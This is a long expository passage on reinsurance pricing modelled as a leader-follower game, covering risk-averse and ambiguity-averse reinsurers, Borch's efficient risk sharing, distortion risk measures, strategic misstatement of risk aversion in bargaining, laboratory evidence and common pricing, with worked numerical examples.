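DeGraba (2005), in *Quantity Discounts from Risk Averse Sellers*, proves in a simple case that a risk-averse seller charges less than a risk-neutral one. A seller with no production costs faces one buyer, whose valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so a risk-neutral seller maximises (1 − p)p and charges 0.5. A risk-averse seller maximises (1 − p)U(p), where U is concave and U(0) = 0. The slope of this expression at 0.5 is 0.5 U′(0.5) − U(0.5). Because U is concave, its average slope between 0 and 0.5 is greater than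 its slope at 0.5, so U(0.5) exceeds 0.5 U′(0.5) and the expression is falling at 0.5. The seller therefore gains by charging less than 0.5. With exponential utility, the best price is 0.44 at a risk aversion of 1 and 0.40 at a risk aversion of 2.

The seller of goods faces the risk that the buyer will not buy, and a lower price reduces that risk. The reinsurer in the game knows exactly how much cover each follower will buy and is certain to collect the premium. Its risk comes from the claims it must pay on that cover, and a higher price reduces this risk because followers then buy less.

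A risk-averse seller of goods also cuts its price when its buyers' decisions move together, whereas a reinsurer raises its price when its clients' losses do. DeGraba shows that a risk-averse seller offers a lower price to one large buyer than to two independent buyers of half the size, and adds that two buyers whose valuations always coincide are equivalent to the large buyer. With exponential utility and a risk aversion of 2, the price per unit is 0.40 for the large buyer and 0.44 for the two independent buyers. For both goods and reinsurance, doubling the amount at stake in one event has the same effect as doubling the seller's risk aversion, as with nm in the reinsurance formula.

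DeGraba also considers why a firm would act on risk aversion when its owners can spread their money over many firms and should prefer that each one maximise expected profit. He points out that managers set the prices, and their pay or product line may depend on the result. The same reason applies to a reinsurer's underwriters.

Auctions follow the same pattern as ordinary goods. *Dual Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First- and Second-Price Auctions* (Li, Lu and O'Keefe, 2025) finds that a risk-averse seller sets a lower reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept, in both auction formats, because a high reserve price can leave the object unsold. The paper models risk-averse sellers as exaggerating the probability of bad outcomes rather than as having a curved utility function, but it notes that earlier work reached the same conclusion with expected utility.

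The answer changes again if the monopolist chooses how much to produce and lets an uncertain market set the price. Producing more then typically puts more money at risk, so a cautious firm has a reason to produce less, which raises the price on average. This analysis goes back to Hayne Leland's 1972 work, which relied on a "principle of increasing uncertainty" about how the riskiness of revenue grows with output. Hau (2004), in *Theory of the firm facing uncertain demand revisited*, reports evidence that real markets easily violate the principle, and derives the exact conditions under which a risk-averse monopolist cuts its output without relying on it. The result for the reinsurer doesn't depend on this principle, because selling a follower less cover never increases what the reinsurer may have to pay, whatever the distribution of losses.

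## The limit of a leader who maximises expected wealth

Many models of reinsurance assume that the leader simply maximises expected wealth. This is the limit of the exponential-utility model as the leader's risk aversion m falls to zero. With one follower, exponentially distributed claims and an agreed loss model, the price factor falls to

1 + η* = 1/(1 − γξ).

For small m, the price factor is higher than this by about mξ/(1 − γξ). With γ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the difference is about 2m, so a leader with m = 0.1 should use a factor of about 2.20. The exact factor is 2.22.

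In the limit, the leader no longer charges for risk but still adds a markup. Insurer 1 still pays twice its expected covered loss, even though the leader would break even at a loading of zero. The condition mξ < 1 is no longer needed, but γξ must still be below 1.

The links between followers' prices vanish too. Let C₁ and C₂ be the leader's payments to two followers when a shared loss occurs. For small m, the leader's cost per unit of time is about

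λ E[C₁ + C₂] + (m/2) λ E[(C₁ + C₂)²].

Only the term mλ E[C₁C₂] involves both contracts, and it tends to zero as m does. In the limit, the leader prices the contracts separately, as in the storm example, and one follower's model affects another's price only through the barycentre model.

The limit approximates a slightly risk-averse leader less well when more followers suffer identical losses. Suppose a leader with m = 0.1 charges everyone the risk-neutral price of 2.00, and claims arrive at rate 2 with mean 1. With one follower, its risk-adjusted profit is 0.444 per unit of time, compared with 0.450 at its best price. With four followers that suffer identical losses, its profit per follower is 0.17, compared with 0.30 at its best price. With five, the profit is zero, because the risk-adjusted cost of covering a unit of expected loss is also 2.00.

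### Two other models with a risk-neutral leader

Chan and Gerber's equation for a leader with exponential utility has the same kind of limit, as described earlier. They also approximate the risk-neutral leader's expected gain, with a leading term of a/4 times the variance of the follower's fortune, where a is the follower's risk aversion. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 2 or 4, this term gives 0.33, and the exact gain is 0.32. The next term increases the approximate gain if the follower's losses are mostly small but occasionally very large.

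A risk-averse leader gains less. In the Brownian model its profit rate is γ²σ²/[2(2γ + m)], which falls from γσ²/4 for a risk-neutral leader to γσ²/6 for one as risk-averse as the follower.

Boonen and Jiang, in *Bowley Insurance with Expected Utility Maximization of the Policyholders*, study an insurer that maximises expected profit from many identical customers. Each customer loses a fixed amount x₀ with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. The number of customers has no effect on the best loading, because expected profits add up. If customers have exponential utility with risk aversion γ, the best loading c satisfies

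γx₀ = ln(A/B) + 1/B − 1/A, where A = 1 + c and B = 1 + c − c/p.

The loading rises with the customer's risk aversion γ and with the probability p of no loss. Boonen and Jiang's numerical example has a possible loss x₀ = 1,000 and p = 0.6. With these values, the equation gives a loading of 54 per cent at γ = 0.0018 and 64 per cent at γ = 0.0022. At γ = 0.002 the loading is 59 per cent, and the customer insures about 515 of the possible loss.

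These loadings are lower than those for rare claims because the loss is more likely. At a loading of 150 per cent, the premium would equal the payout and nobody would buy. As p approaches 1, B approaches 1 and the condition becomes γx₀ = ln(1 + c) + 1 − 1/(1 + c), which is the earlier one-follower formula with m = 0 and fixed-size claims. In this limit, the loading at γ = 0.002 is 259 per cent.

### Doubt about the loss model

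A leader that is indifferent to risk may still worry that its loss model is wrong. In Kroell and colleagues' main model, the leader evaluates its prices under the worst loss model it can imagine, but it subtracts less for a model the further that model lies from the followers' models. Its ambiguity aversion ε sets how much weight it gives to this worry. If there is a single reference model P and the leader's final wealth is Y, it values its position at

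min over Q of { E_Q[Y] + (1/ε) D(Q‖P) },

where Q ranges over alternative models and D is relative entropy. When ε is small, the penalty for leaving P is large, and the leader stays close to P. When ε is large, it considers much more pessimistic models.

This objective turns out to be the certainty equivalent of a leader with exponential utility:

−(1/m) ln E[exp(−mY)] = min over Q of { E_Q[Y] + (1/m) D(Q‖P) }.

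Probabilists know this identity as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. To prove it, let Q* be the model that multiplies the probability of each outcome under P by exp(−mY) and rescales the result to add up to 1. Substituting the definition of Q* into the relative entropy gives, for every Q,

E_Q[Y] + (1/m) D(Q‖P) = −(1/m) ln E[exp(−mY)] + (1/m) D(Q‖Q*).

The last term is zero if Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the worst model and the remaining term is the minimum.

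For example, with the earlier loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability and m = 0.5, the worst model raises the probability of losing 2 from 50 to 73 per cent, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.46. Subtracting the penalty term of 0.22 gives the certainty-equivalent cost of 1.24 found earlier.

With several followers, Kroell and colleagues replace D(Q‖P) with the weighted sum of relative entropies that defines the barycentre model. This sum differs from the relative entropy with respect to the barycentre only by a constant, which does not affect prices, so the identity still applies with the barycentre as P. A leader who maximises expected wealth with ambiguity aversion ε therefore sets the same prices as a leader with exponential utility, risk aversion m = ε and no doubt about the barycentre model.

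Comparing two of Kroell and colleagues' theorems gives the same result. Theorem 4.4 gives the equilibrium for a leader that maximises expected wealth, and Theorem 6.2 for a leader with exponential utility. Both allow for doubt about the loss model, and in both the leader prices as if it multiplied the barycentre frequency of each loss event by a weight that depends on C, its total payment to all followers in that event. The table shows the weights when the leader's aversion to risk and its aversion to doubt about the loss model are each either 0 or 0.1.

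| Leader | Weight | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth, no doubt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected wealth, with doubt | exp(εC) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Exponential utility, no doubt | exp(mC) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Exponential utility, with doubt | exp(mC + (ε/m)[exp(mC) − 1]) | 1.23 | 3.15 | 4,399 |

When ε = 0, the weight in Theorem 6.2 reduces to exp(mC), and the price equations become those of Theorem 4.4 with m in place of ε. The storm price factors found earlier for a risk-averse leader with ε = 0.1, 4.32 for insurer 1 and 2.37 for insurer 2, are therefore also what a leader who maximises expected wealth would charge when m = 0.1.

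Doubt changes the leader's loss model only for claims that the leader would help pay, so the frequency of claims below every follower's retention limit stays at its barycentre value. Above a limit, the leader expects more claims than under the barycentre model, and the gap grows with the size of the claim. A cap on cover stops this growth. In one of Kroell and colleagues' examples, the leader pays each of two insurers at most 1 per storm, so at ε = 0.15 it multiplies the frequency of even the largest storms by at most exp(0.3), or about 1.35.

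Doubt can also reverse the effect of a cap on the price. In that example, when there is no doubt, insurer 2's loading falls as the cap rises, because insurer 2 expects more large storms than the leader does and the leader can therefore cover them at a lower expected cost. At ε = 0.1 the loading rises with the cap, because the leader now puts much more weight on large storms. Insurer 1's loading rises with the cap in both cases, and steeply when ε = 0.1.

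### Counting both contracts

The links between followers disappear for a leader that only maximises expected wealth, but return if the leader doubts its loss model. Kroell and colleagues measure this effect with two insurers that buy proportional cover against shared losses of equal size. Both insurers have a risk aversion of 0.5 and model claims with a Gamma distribution. Insurer 1's model has a claim rate of 2, shape 1.5 and scale 1, while insurer 2's has a claim rate of 2.5, shape 2 and scale 1.25. They calculate each insurer's loading twice, both times using only that insurer's loss model. In one calculation the leader considers that contract alone, and in the other it also counts what it must pay the other insurer.

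| Ambiguity aversion ε | Insurer 1, priced alone | Insurer 1, both contracts counted | Insurer 2, priced alone | Insurer 2, both contracts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.726 | 1.726 | 5.926 | 5.926 |
| 0.1 | 1.802 | 1.866 | 6.033 | 6.117 |
| 0.2 | 1.878 | 2.012 | 6.148 | 6.305 |

When there is no doubt, the second contract makes no difference to insurer 1's loading. At ε = 0.2, doubt adds 0.15 to that loading if the leader considers insurer 1's contract alone and 0.29 if it counts both. Counting both contracts has almost the same effect as doubling ε: insurer 1 pays 1.866 at ε = 0.1 with both contracts counted and 1.878 at ε = 0.2 when priced alone. For two identical followers the match would be exact, as with nm in the formula for a risk-averse leader. Here the effect is slightly smaller because insurer 2 passes on a smaller share of each loss than insurer 1.

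Insurer 2's loading is much higher but less sensitive to doubt, again because most of its price is markup. With both contracts counted, insurer 2's price factor rises by 5 per cent between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2, compared with 10 per cent for insurer 1.

The links also limit which losses the leader can cover. For Gamma claims with scale ξ, Kroell and colleagues require ξ to be at most 1/(nε) for n insurers. With ten insurers and ε = 0.1, the scale can be at most 1, the same limit that a risk-averse leader with m = 0.1 and ten followers faced. Replacing risk aversion with doubt therefore does not help a leader insure heavier-tailed claims.

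### Why the two aversions together break the model

The last row of the table of weights is for a leader with both aversions. Under exponential utility, a payment of C reduces the leader's utility by a proportion exp(mC) − 1. The worst loss model then raises the frequency of each loss event by a factor exponential in that proportion, which makes the weight an exponential of an exponential of C. If claim sizes are exponentially distributed, their density falls only exponentially, so the weights eventually grow faster than the claims become rare. Uncapped excess-of-loss cover and proportional cover then have infinite cost for any positive m and ε.

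Kroell and colleagues state that the whole equilibrium for a leader with exponential utility approaches the one for a wealth-maximising leader as m falls to zero. This is correct if covered losses are bounded. If cover is uncapped, the weight on any given claim still approaches exp(εC), but no equilibrium exists at any positive m. The wealth-maximising leader's equilibrium does exist, as long as ε is small enough.

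A practical contract may not come near the breakdown. Suppose a leader covers one follower with γ = 0.5 against exponentially distributed claims of mean 1, and caps its payment per claim. The table compares a leader whose risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are both 0.1 with a leader who has a risk aversion of 0.2 and no ambiguity aversion.

| Cap on payment per claim | Price factor, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 | Price factor, m = 0.2 and no doubt |
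|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| 40 | about 20 million | 2.50 |

For moderate payments, the two aversions add, because the logarithm of the combined weight is close to (m + ε)C when mC is small. The price barely changes as the cap rises from 10 to 30, and the follower would hardly notice the difference. The price rises very steeply between caps of 30 and 40 because of claims that exceed the follower's limit by more than about 35 times the mean claim. Roughly one in 1.6 quadrillion of the claims above the limit is that large.

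The margin is much thinner when the leader is more cautious or covers several followers against the same loss. If both aversions are 0.2, or if they are 0.1 and two identical followers suffer the same losses, the weights overwhelm the tail at about 12 times the mean claim. About one in 120,000 claims above the limit is that large. A reinsurer with many clients in one hurricane zone could not rule out such a claim, and its price would depend heavily on the cap it chose.

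In the combined model, the penalty for departing from the reference model also varies with the leader's current expected utility, an approach Pascal Maenhout introduced in 2004 for portfolio problems. This keeps doubt equally important as the leader becomes richer. With a constant penalty, even capped cover would have infinite cost, because the number of claims during a contract has no upper limit and total losses could still be large enough for the double exponential to diverge.

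### Is expected wealth the better objective?

Kroell and colleagues argue for expected wealth because it avoids penalising large losses twice. This argument supports using one exponential penalty instead of two, but not choosing expected wealth over exponential utility. A leader with exponential utility and no doubt about its loss model also penalises tail losses once, and it sets the same prices.

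The choice matters more for how a modeller interprets and estimates the parameter. A reinsurer's doubt about motor claims should shrink as data accumulate, but its dislike of risk need not. A reinsurer could also trust its motor model but distrust its hurricane model. It would then need a different ε for each kind of loss, and a single risk aversion m could not reproduce the resulting prices. Kroell and colleagues use one constant ε for all losses, so nobody could tell from the prices in their game which motive the leader has.

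Other authors keep both aversions and restrict what the leader can doubt. In Hu and colleagues' model, the leader distrusts only the claim rate and takes the distribution of claim sizes as given. Gu and colleagues obtain the same formula as a special case, in which the leader multiplies its usual price by

exp[ εξ exp(−α/ξ) / (1 − mξ) ].

This factor is finite whenever mξ is below 1, because the leader averages over claim sizes before taking the outer exponential. With γ = 0.5, ξ = 1 and both of the leader's aversions at 0.1, it raises the price factor from 2.22 to 2.27. If the leader also distrusted the claim sizes, the price factor would be 2.55 with a cap of 10. Restricting doubt to the claim rate solves the mathematical problem, but it ignores the possibility that extreme claims are more likely than the model implies, which should worry a reinsurer most.

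Gu and colleagues also let the follower doubt the claim rate, which makes it buy more cover at any given price. Under their formula, a leader without doubts of its own charges this follower the same price as a follower without doubts. But the formula holds the follower's adjustment for doubt fixed when the leader considers a different price. The adjustment grows as the follower retains more, which makes the follower less willing to give up cover. A risk-neutral leader that allows for this charges a factor of about 2.22 instead of 2.00 to a follower with γ = 0.5, ξ = 1 and an ambiguity aversion of 0.1.

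Changing the penalty is another way to keep doubt about large claims manageable. *Stackelberg differential game for insurance under model ambiguity* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) penalises alternative models by a squared distance instead of relative entropy. The buyer and the seller both maximise expected wealth and are ambiguity-averse about both the rate and the size of losses. The buyer's best contract is proportional cover for less than half of each loss, and the covered share rises with the buyer's ambiguity aversion and falls with the seller's. With Brownian losses and exponential utility, the covered share γ/(2γ + m) is also below one half, and it rises with the buyer's risk aversion and falls with the seller's.

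The resemblance arises because, under a squared penalty, the leader's doubt about its model adds a charge for variance. If the leader pays C per claim, its worst-case model multiplies the frequency of that claim by 1 + εC, and its cost per unit of time becomes λE[C] + (ε/2)λE[C²]. This cost is finite for any claims with a finite variance, including many for which exponential weights would make it infinite. However, the squared penalty gives less extra weight to very large claims than relative entropy does. At ε = 0.1, the leader triples the frequency of a claim that costs it 20, whereas with relative entropy it would multiply the frequency by more than seven.

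## Efficiency and the division of the gains

A leader that marks up its price sells less cover than would be best for the two sides together, so part of the possible gain from trade is lost. Measuring this loss requires knowing how the parties would share the risk if neither were trying to profit from the price.

### Borch's rule

A contract is Pareto efficient if no other contract would make one party better off without making another worse off. Karl Borch showed that this requires the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities to be the same in every state of the world, a condition that Lemaire and Quairiere apply to reinsurance in *Chains of Reinsurance Revisited*. If the ratio differed between two states, both parties could gain by moving money between those states.

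Under exponential utility, the follower's marginal utility at wealth w is exp(−γw) and the leader's is exp(−mw). Their ratio is constant if γ times the follower's wealth minus m times the leader's wealth is constant. To keep the ratio constant when a claim reduces their joint wealth by 1, the follower must bear m/(γ + m) of the claim and the leader γ/(γ + m). Each party's share is proportional to its risk tolerance. With γ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the follower's tolerance is 2 and the leader's is 10, so the follower should keep one sixth of every claim. The rule does not determine the premium, because a sure payment between the parties does not affect whether the ratio is constant.

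Borch's rule also applies to a group, whose members share their total losses in proportion to their risk tolerance. Suppose the same storms cause equal losses to two such followers. Each has 2 of the group's total tolerance of 14, so each should bear one seventh of the joint loss, which equals two sevenths of its own. This is more than the one sixth it would bear as the only follower, because the leader now also bears part of the other follower's loss.

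### How a small gain divides

Let q = m/γ again be the leader's risk aversion divided by the follower's. The efficient share for the follower to keep is q/(1 + q). In Chan and Gerber's equilibrium for small risks, the follower keeps (1 + q)/(2 + q), which is always larger.

Their approximations also show who gets the gain when the leader is risk-neutral. If the follower has risk aversion a and its fortune X has mean μ and variance σ², its certainty equivalent without reinsurance is about μ − aσ²/2. An efficient contract would pass all the risk to the risk-neutral leader, so the possible gain is about aσ²/2.

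In equilibrium, the price is about 1 − (a/2)(X − μ) and the payment is −(X − μ)/2 plus a constant. The leader's expected gain is the covariance of the two, aσ²/4. The follower pays this amount and still bears half of the risk, which has a variance of σ²/4 and lowers its certainty equivalent by another aσ²/8. The follower's certainty equivalent is now μ − 3aσ²/8, a gain of aσ²/8. The leader takes half of the possible gain, the follower gets a quarter, and a quarter is lost. Any monopolist with a constant unit cost and linear demand produces the same split, and the follower's demand for cover is linear when risks are small.

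By the same calculation, a risk-averse leader gets a fraction (1 + q)/(2 + q) of the possible gain, the follower gets (1 + q)/(2 + q)², and the remaining 1/(2 + q)² is lost.

| Leader's risk aversion over follower's, q | Efficient share kept | Share kept in equilibrium | Gain to leader | Gain to follower | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 55% | 55% | 25% | 21% |
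| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 14% | 3% |

The equilibrium is closer to efficient when the leader is more risk-averse, but only because there is less to gain from trade. At q = 4 the possible gain is a fifth of what it is at q = 0.

The follower's equilibrium share is the one Gerber found in 1984 for proportional cover of normally distributed claims. Lemaire and Quairiere call it counter-intuitive that the insurer always keeps at least half of its claims, and prove that the result is inefficient. For any premium in Gerber's game, another premium combined with Borch's share makes both parties better off.

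For example, suppose both parties have a risk aversion of 0.5 and the claims have a variance of 4 per unit of time, as insurer 1's do. In equilibrium the follower passes on a third of its claims. If it passed on half instead, its costs would fall by 0.53 and the leader's would rise by 0.47. Both would gain if the follower paid an extra premium between these two amounts. The leader's single posted price rules out this trade, as it ruled out the second unit of cover in the report's first example.

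Reversing the roles does not remove the inefficiency, because whichever side sets the price trades less than the efficient amount to get better terms. Lemaire and Quairiere mention a version in which the reinsurer states how much it would sell at each loading and the insurer then picks the loading, which they consider even less realistic. With γ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the insurer would pass on 71 per cent of its claims in this version, compared with 45 per cent when the reinsurer sets the price and 83 per cent under Borch's rule.

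### How finely the leader can price

The split is different when the leader can set only one loading and the follower buys excess-of-loss cover. Suppose claims arrive at rate 2 with mean size 1, the follower has γ = 0.5 and the leader is risk-neutral. Without cover the follower's cost is 4.0, and the leader could carry the same claims for 2.0, so the possible gain is 2.0 per unit of time. The leader's best price factor is 2. At that price the follower gains 1.0, twice the leader's 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is lost.

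Each claim can be divided into thin layers. A follower that keeps every layer below height y would pay up to exp(0.5y) times the expected cost for the layer at y, so at a price factor of 2 it buys every layer above its limit of 1.386. Together, these layers cost the leader 0.5, sell for 1.0 and are worth 2.0 to the follower. The leader cannot charge more for the highest layers, which the follower values most, without also raising the price of those just above the limit. The layers below 1.386 are worth between one and two times their cost to the follower, so it keeps them at this price.

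The leader does better if it can charge a separate loading for each claim size, much as Chan and Gerber's leader sets a price for each state. It also does better if it sells only proportional cover, since the follower then cannot pick out the underpriced layers.

| What the leader sells | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess-of-loss cover at one loading | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
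| Proportional cover at one loading | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Any cover, with a loading for each claim size | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Full cover for a fixed fee plus expected claims | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Finer pricing can help the follower as well as the leader. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 2 or 4, pricing each state separately raises the leader's gain and also raises the follower's from 0.11 to 0.14, out of a possible total of 0.62. The single loading left the follower with so little cover that both sides could gain from better prices.

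In the last row of the table, the leader uses a two-part tariff. It sells cover at its expected cost, so the follower buys the efficient amount, and then charges a fixed fee equal to the whole gain. Toxvaerd's *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* draws the same contrast for trade in goods, where a flat price per unit is inefficient for the two sides together, while two-part tariffs and all-or-nothing offers are efficient. Corcos (2023) finds that an insurance monopoly with a two-part tariff can reach the same equilibrium as a competitive insurer but captures all the surplus. Customers keep some of the surplus if they can reduce their losses themselves, because this gives them an alternative to buying cover.

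To set a fixed fee well, the leader must know the follower's γ precisely. In this example, the follower will pay a fee of up to 2.0. A leader that overestimated γ as 0.6 would ask for 3.0 and sell nothing, and one that underestimated it as 0.4 would ask for 1.33 and lose a third of its profit. With a single loading, errors of this size cost the leader only about 4 per cent of its profit. This may be one reason for a real reinsurer to prefer a single loading.

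### Efficiency when the parties disagree

If the follower and the leader hold different loss models, Borch's condition compares marginal utilities weighted by each party's own view of how likely a claim is. With a risk-neutral leader, the follower should keep

ln(q(z)/v(z))/γ

of a claim of size z, where v(z) is the claim frequency in the follower's model and q(z) is the frequency in the leader's. If this amount is negative, the follower should keep nothing. The follower should keep part of a claim only if the leader considers such claims more frequent than the follower does.

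In the storm example with equal weights, the leader expects exp(0.1z) times as many claims of size z as insurer 1 does, so insurer 1 should keep 20 per cent of each claim. The leader expects fewer claims than insurer 2 at every size, so insurer 2 should insure fully. The table compares these contracts with the equilibrium, in which insurer 1 keeps the first 2.00 of each claim and insurer 2 keeps the first 1.44.

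| Gain per unit of time | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gain | 1.58 | 5.86 |
| Leader's gain, by the pooled model | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Follower's gain, by its own model | 0.74 | 3.38 |
| Gain lost | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Follower's gain, by the pooled model | 1.76 | 1.10 |

Insurer 1, the optimist, loses a third of its possible gain, while the pessimist, whose price is lower under the pooled model, loses a fifth.

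These figures measure each party's gain under its own loss model, although at most one model can be right. Insurer 2 appears to gain the most, but part of its gain arises because it is more pessimistic about its losses than the leader is. If the pooled model were correct, insurer 1 would gain more from its contract than insurer 2. A contract that is efficient under the parties' own models may therefore partly be a bet between them, and a regulator would have reason not to count the gains from that bet as a benefit of reinsurance.

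### Followers who gain nothing

Much recent work replaces the follower's exponential utility with a distortion risk measure, which values a loss X ≥ 0 at

ρ(X) = ∫ T(P(X > y)) dy, taken over all y from 0 upwards.

The function T rises from T(0) = 0 to T(1) = 1 and sets the weight given to each probability. If T(t) = t, the risk measure is the expected loss. If T(t) = √t, a 1 per cent chance of a loss counts as 10 per cent. Tail Value-at-Risk, the average of the worst outcomes, is another such measure.

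Under a distortion risk measure, doubling a loss doubles its cost. With T(t) = √t, an even chance of losing 2 costs 1.41 and an even chance of losing 4 costs 2.83. Under exponential utility the cost more than doubles, from 1.24 to 2.87 in the earlier coin-toss example. Under the distortion measure, the value of covering one layer of a loss also does not depend on which other layers the follower keeps.

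This independence lets the leader take the whole gain from trade. Suppose X is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and T(t) = √t. The follower then values the layer at height y at exp(0.5y) times its expected cost, as the exponential-utility follower above did. If a risk-neutral leader charges exactly this for each layer, the follower is indifferent between full cover and no cover. The leader can sell full cover for 2.0 at an expected cost of 1.0, a gain of 1.0.

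The same price list would fail with the exponential-utility follower, which would buy the first 1.386 of each claim and keep the rest. Covering the bottom of a claim makes the top hurt less, so the follower would not pay the high prices for the upper layers. Its total cost would be 3.0 instead of 4.0, and the leader would earn 0.5, no more than it earns with a single loading. The follower in Chan and Gerber's game is protected against such pricing because each further unit of cover is worth less to it.

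*Bowley vs. Pareto Optima in Reinsurance Contracting*, by Boonen and Ghossoub, proves that if the follower uses a distortion risk measure with a concave distortion function, and so is risk-averse, every equilibrium contract is efficient and leaves the follower exactly as well off as without reinsurance. It also proves the converse, that any efficient contract that leaves the follower indifferent can arise as an equilibrium. The only condition on the leader's preferences is that adding a sure amount to its loss adds the same amount to its valuation of that loss, and an exponential-utility certainty equivalent satisfies this condition.

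Boonen and Ghossoub warn against using the Bowley solution to predict contracts, because it leaves the buyer with no gain and so no reason to accept. In their comparison, competition in a complete market is also efficient but leaves the reinsurer with no gain, and bargaining can put the premium anywhere in between. The objection to the Bowley solution is partly a technicality, because the reinsurer could cut its price slightly to give the buyer a reason to accept. But the buyer would still get almost none of the gain.

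Ghossoub and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg equilibria with multiple policyholders*, extend the result to a monopolist with many customers. They apply it to flood insurance in the United States and find that a central insurer has a strong incentive to raise premiums, which they take as an argument for regulation. Ghossoub, Zhu and Chong (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures*, find that customers who insure one another instead avoid the monopolist's prices but have a lower average welfare gain than in the centralised market. Andraos and colleagues, in their work on large reinsurance markets, find that adding a second reinsurer also lets the insurers gain.

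The result holds even if the follower does not dislike every risk. In their 2026 paper on probability weighting, Andraos and colleagues let T have any shape, with a risk-neutral leader and one follower. The leader fully covers every layer whose probability the follower overweights and none of the layers whose probability the follower underweights. The follower again gains nothing.

The shape of T therefore determines the form of cover. A follower that overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, as psychologists often find people do, buys cover above a deductible. If its losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and it overweights probabilities below 0.32, it insures the part of each loss above 6.8. A follower that looks only at the 99th percentile of its losses insures everything up to that percentile and nothing above it, because it ignores the worst 1 per cent of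 outcomes.

### Misstating one's risk aversion

So far the leader has known the follower's risk aversion. In *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (Anthropelos and Boonen, 2019), each side instead announces its own risk aversion and may misstate it. A bargaining rule then picks the contract that would be efficient if the announcements were true and divides the apparent gain in fixed proportions. Both sides use distortion risk measures of the same family.

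In their example, the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1. A party with parameter g values it at 1 + g ln 100, a weighted average of the expected loss and the mean of the worst 1 per cent of losses. The insurer's true parameter is 2/3 and the reinsurer's is 1/3, so passing on the whole loss creates a gain of 1.54. If both were honest about their parameters and the rule gave the reinsurer four fifths of the gain, the reinsurer would get 1.23 and the insurer 0.31.

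When both sides can misstate their parameters, each has a reason to imitate the other. The insurer wants to seem less worried so that it pays less, and the reinsurer wants to seem more worried so that it can charge more. In every equilibrium in which anyone gains, both announce the same value, somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The insurer still passes on the whole loss, so the outcome is still efficient, but the premium can be anywhere between 2.54 and 4.07. The proportions in the bargaining rule no longer matter. If one side announces first, it names the other's true parameter and takes the whole gain, even under a rule that favours the other side.

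Misstatements do not reduce the total gain here because the efficient contract is the same for every pair of announcements in which the insurer seems at least as risk-averse as the reinsurer. This would not hold under exponential utility, where the efficient share depends on both risk aversions. If both parties had a risk aversion of 0.5 and the follower claimed 0.25, the follower would keep two thirds of a small risk under Borch's rule instead of half. This would lose a ninth of the possible gain, the same fraction as when the leader sets a price.

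### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have run experiments on games with this structure since about 1960, using trade in goods instead of reinsurance. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker studied pairs of one buyer and one seller who negotiated a price and a quantity together. They argued that the pairs tend to agree on the efficient quantity even when each player knows only its own payoffs. *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* objects that the theory behind this prediction requires both players to know both sets of payoffs, and that artifacts in the results severely limit what one can infer from them.

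Fouraker, Siegel and Harnett (1962), in *An Experimental Disposition of Alternative Bilateral Monopoly Models Under Conditions of Price Leadership*, changed the rules to give one side the advantage of price leadership, which the reinsurer has here. The theory then predicts an inefficient outcome, and the results generally supported it, since the same kind of players were inefficient under price leadership but close to efficient when the two sides negotiated as equals. The experimenters could also move the typical contract to the midpoint of the efficient ones by changing the experimental conditions.

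Later experiments on supply chains agree less closely with the theory. In a wholesale-price contract, a supplier sets a price per unit and a retailer chooses how much to order. *Experimental Investigation of Supplier-Retailer Contracts* (Keser and Paleologo, 2004) reports that wholesale prices and orders were both lower than predicted. The total gain was about as large as predicted, but the two sides shared it more equally.

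Low prices should have led to large orders, but the retailers bought less than their predicted best response. They may have been resisting an unequal split or trying to avoid the risk of ordering too much. Either motive would matter to a reinsurer. A client that refuses cover because it considers the price unfair is harder to exploit than the follower in the model, and a leader that expects such refusals would set a loading below η*.

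## Common prices, private information and rival leaders

So far, the leader has quoted each follower its own price, known every follower's risk aversion and loss model, and faced no competitors. Real reinsurers often lack these advantages.

### One price for everyone

Take again insurers 1 and 2 with different risks that everyone agrees on, to whom a risk-neutral leader would charge separate price factors of 2.00 and 2.67. If it has to charge both the same factor y = 1 + η, its expected profit per unit of time is

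(y − 1) · (2/y² + 3.125/y^1.6).

The two fractions are the demand curves derived earlier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(y − 1)/y = 1/e,

where e is the average of the two elasticities, 2 and 1.6, weighted by the expected cover each insurer buys at that price. The solution is y = 2.38. At this price insurer 1 buys expected cover of 0.35 and insurer 2 buys 0.78, so the average elasticity is 1.725.

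| Per unit of time | Separate prices | Common price |
|---|---|---|
| Price factor, insurer 1 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| Price factor, insurer 2 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| Total cost, insurer 1 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| Total cost, insurer 2 | 5.44 | 5.24 |
| Leader's profit | 1.58 | 1.56 |

The common price lowers the leader's profit by only about 1 per cent. Insurer 2 gains slightly more than insurer 1 loses, and the three parties together are slightly better off.

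Claim rates affect the common price, although they do not affect separate prices. If insurer 1 had ten times as many claims, it would dominate the average and the common factor would fall to 2.07.

### Insurers who watch each other

Under a common loading, the premium still varies with each insurer's expected losses. In Hu and Kong's model, the reinsurer instead charges every insurer the same premium p for taking over all of its claims, and p/2 for taking over half of them. A low-risk insurer therefore pays a much higher markup over its expected losses than a high-risk one.

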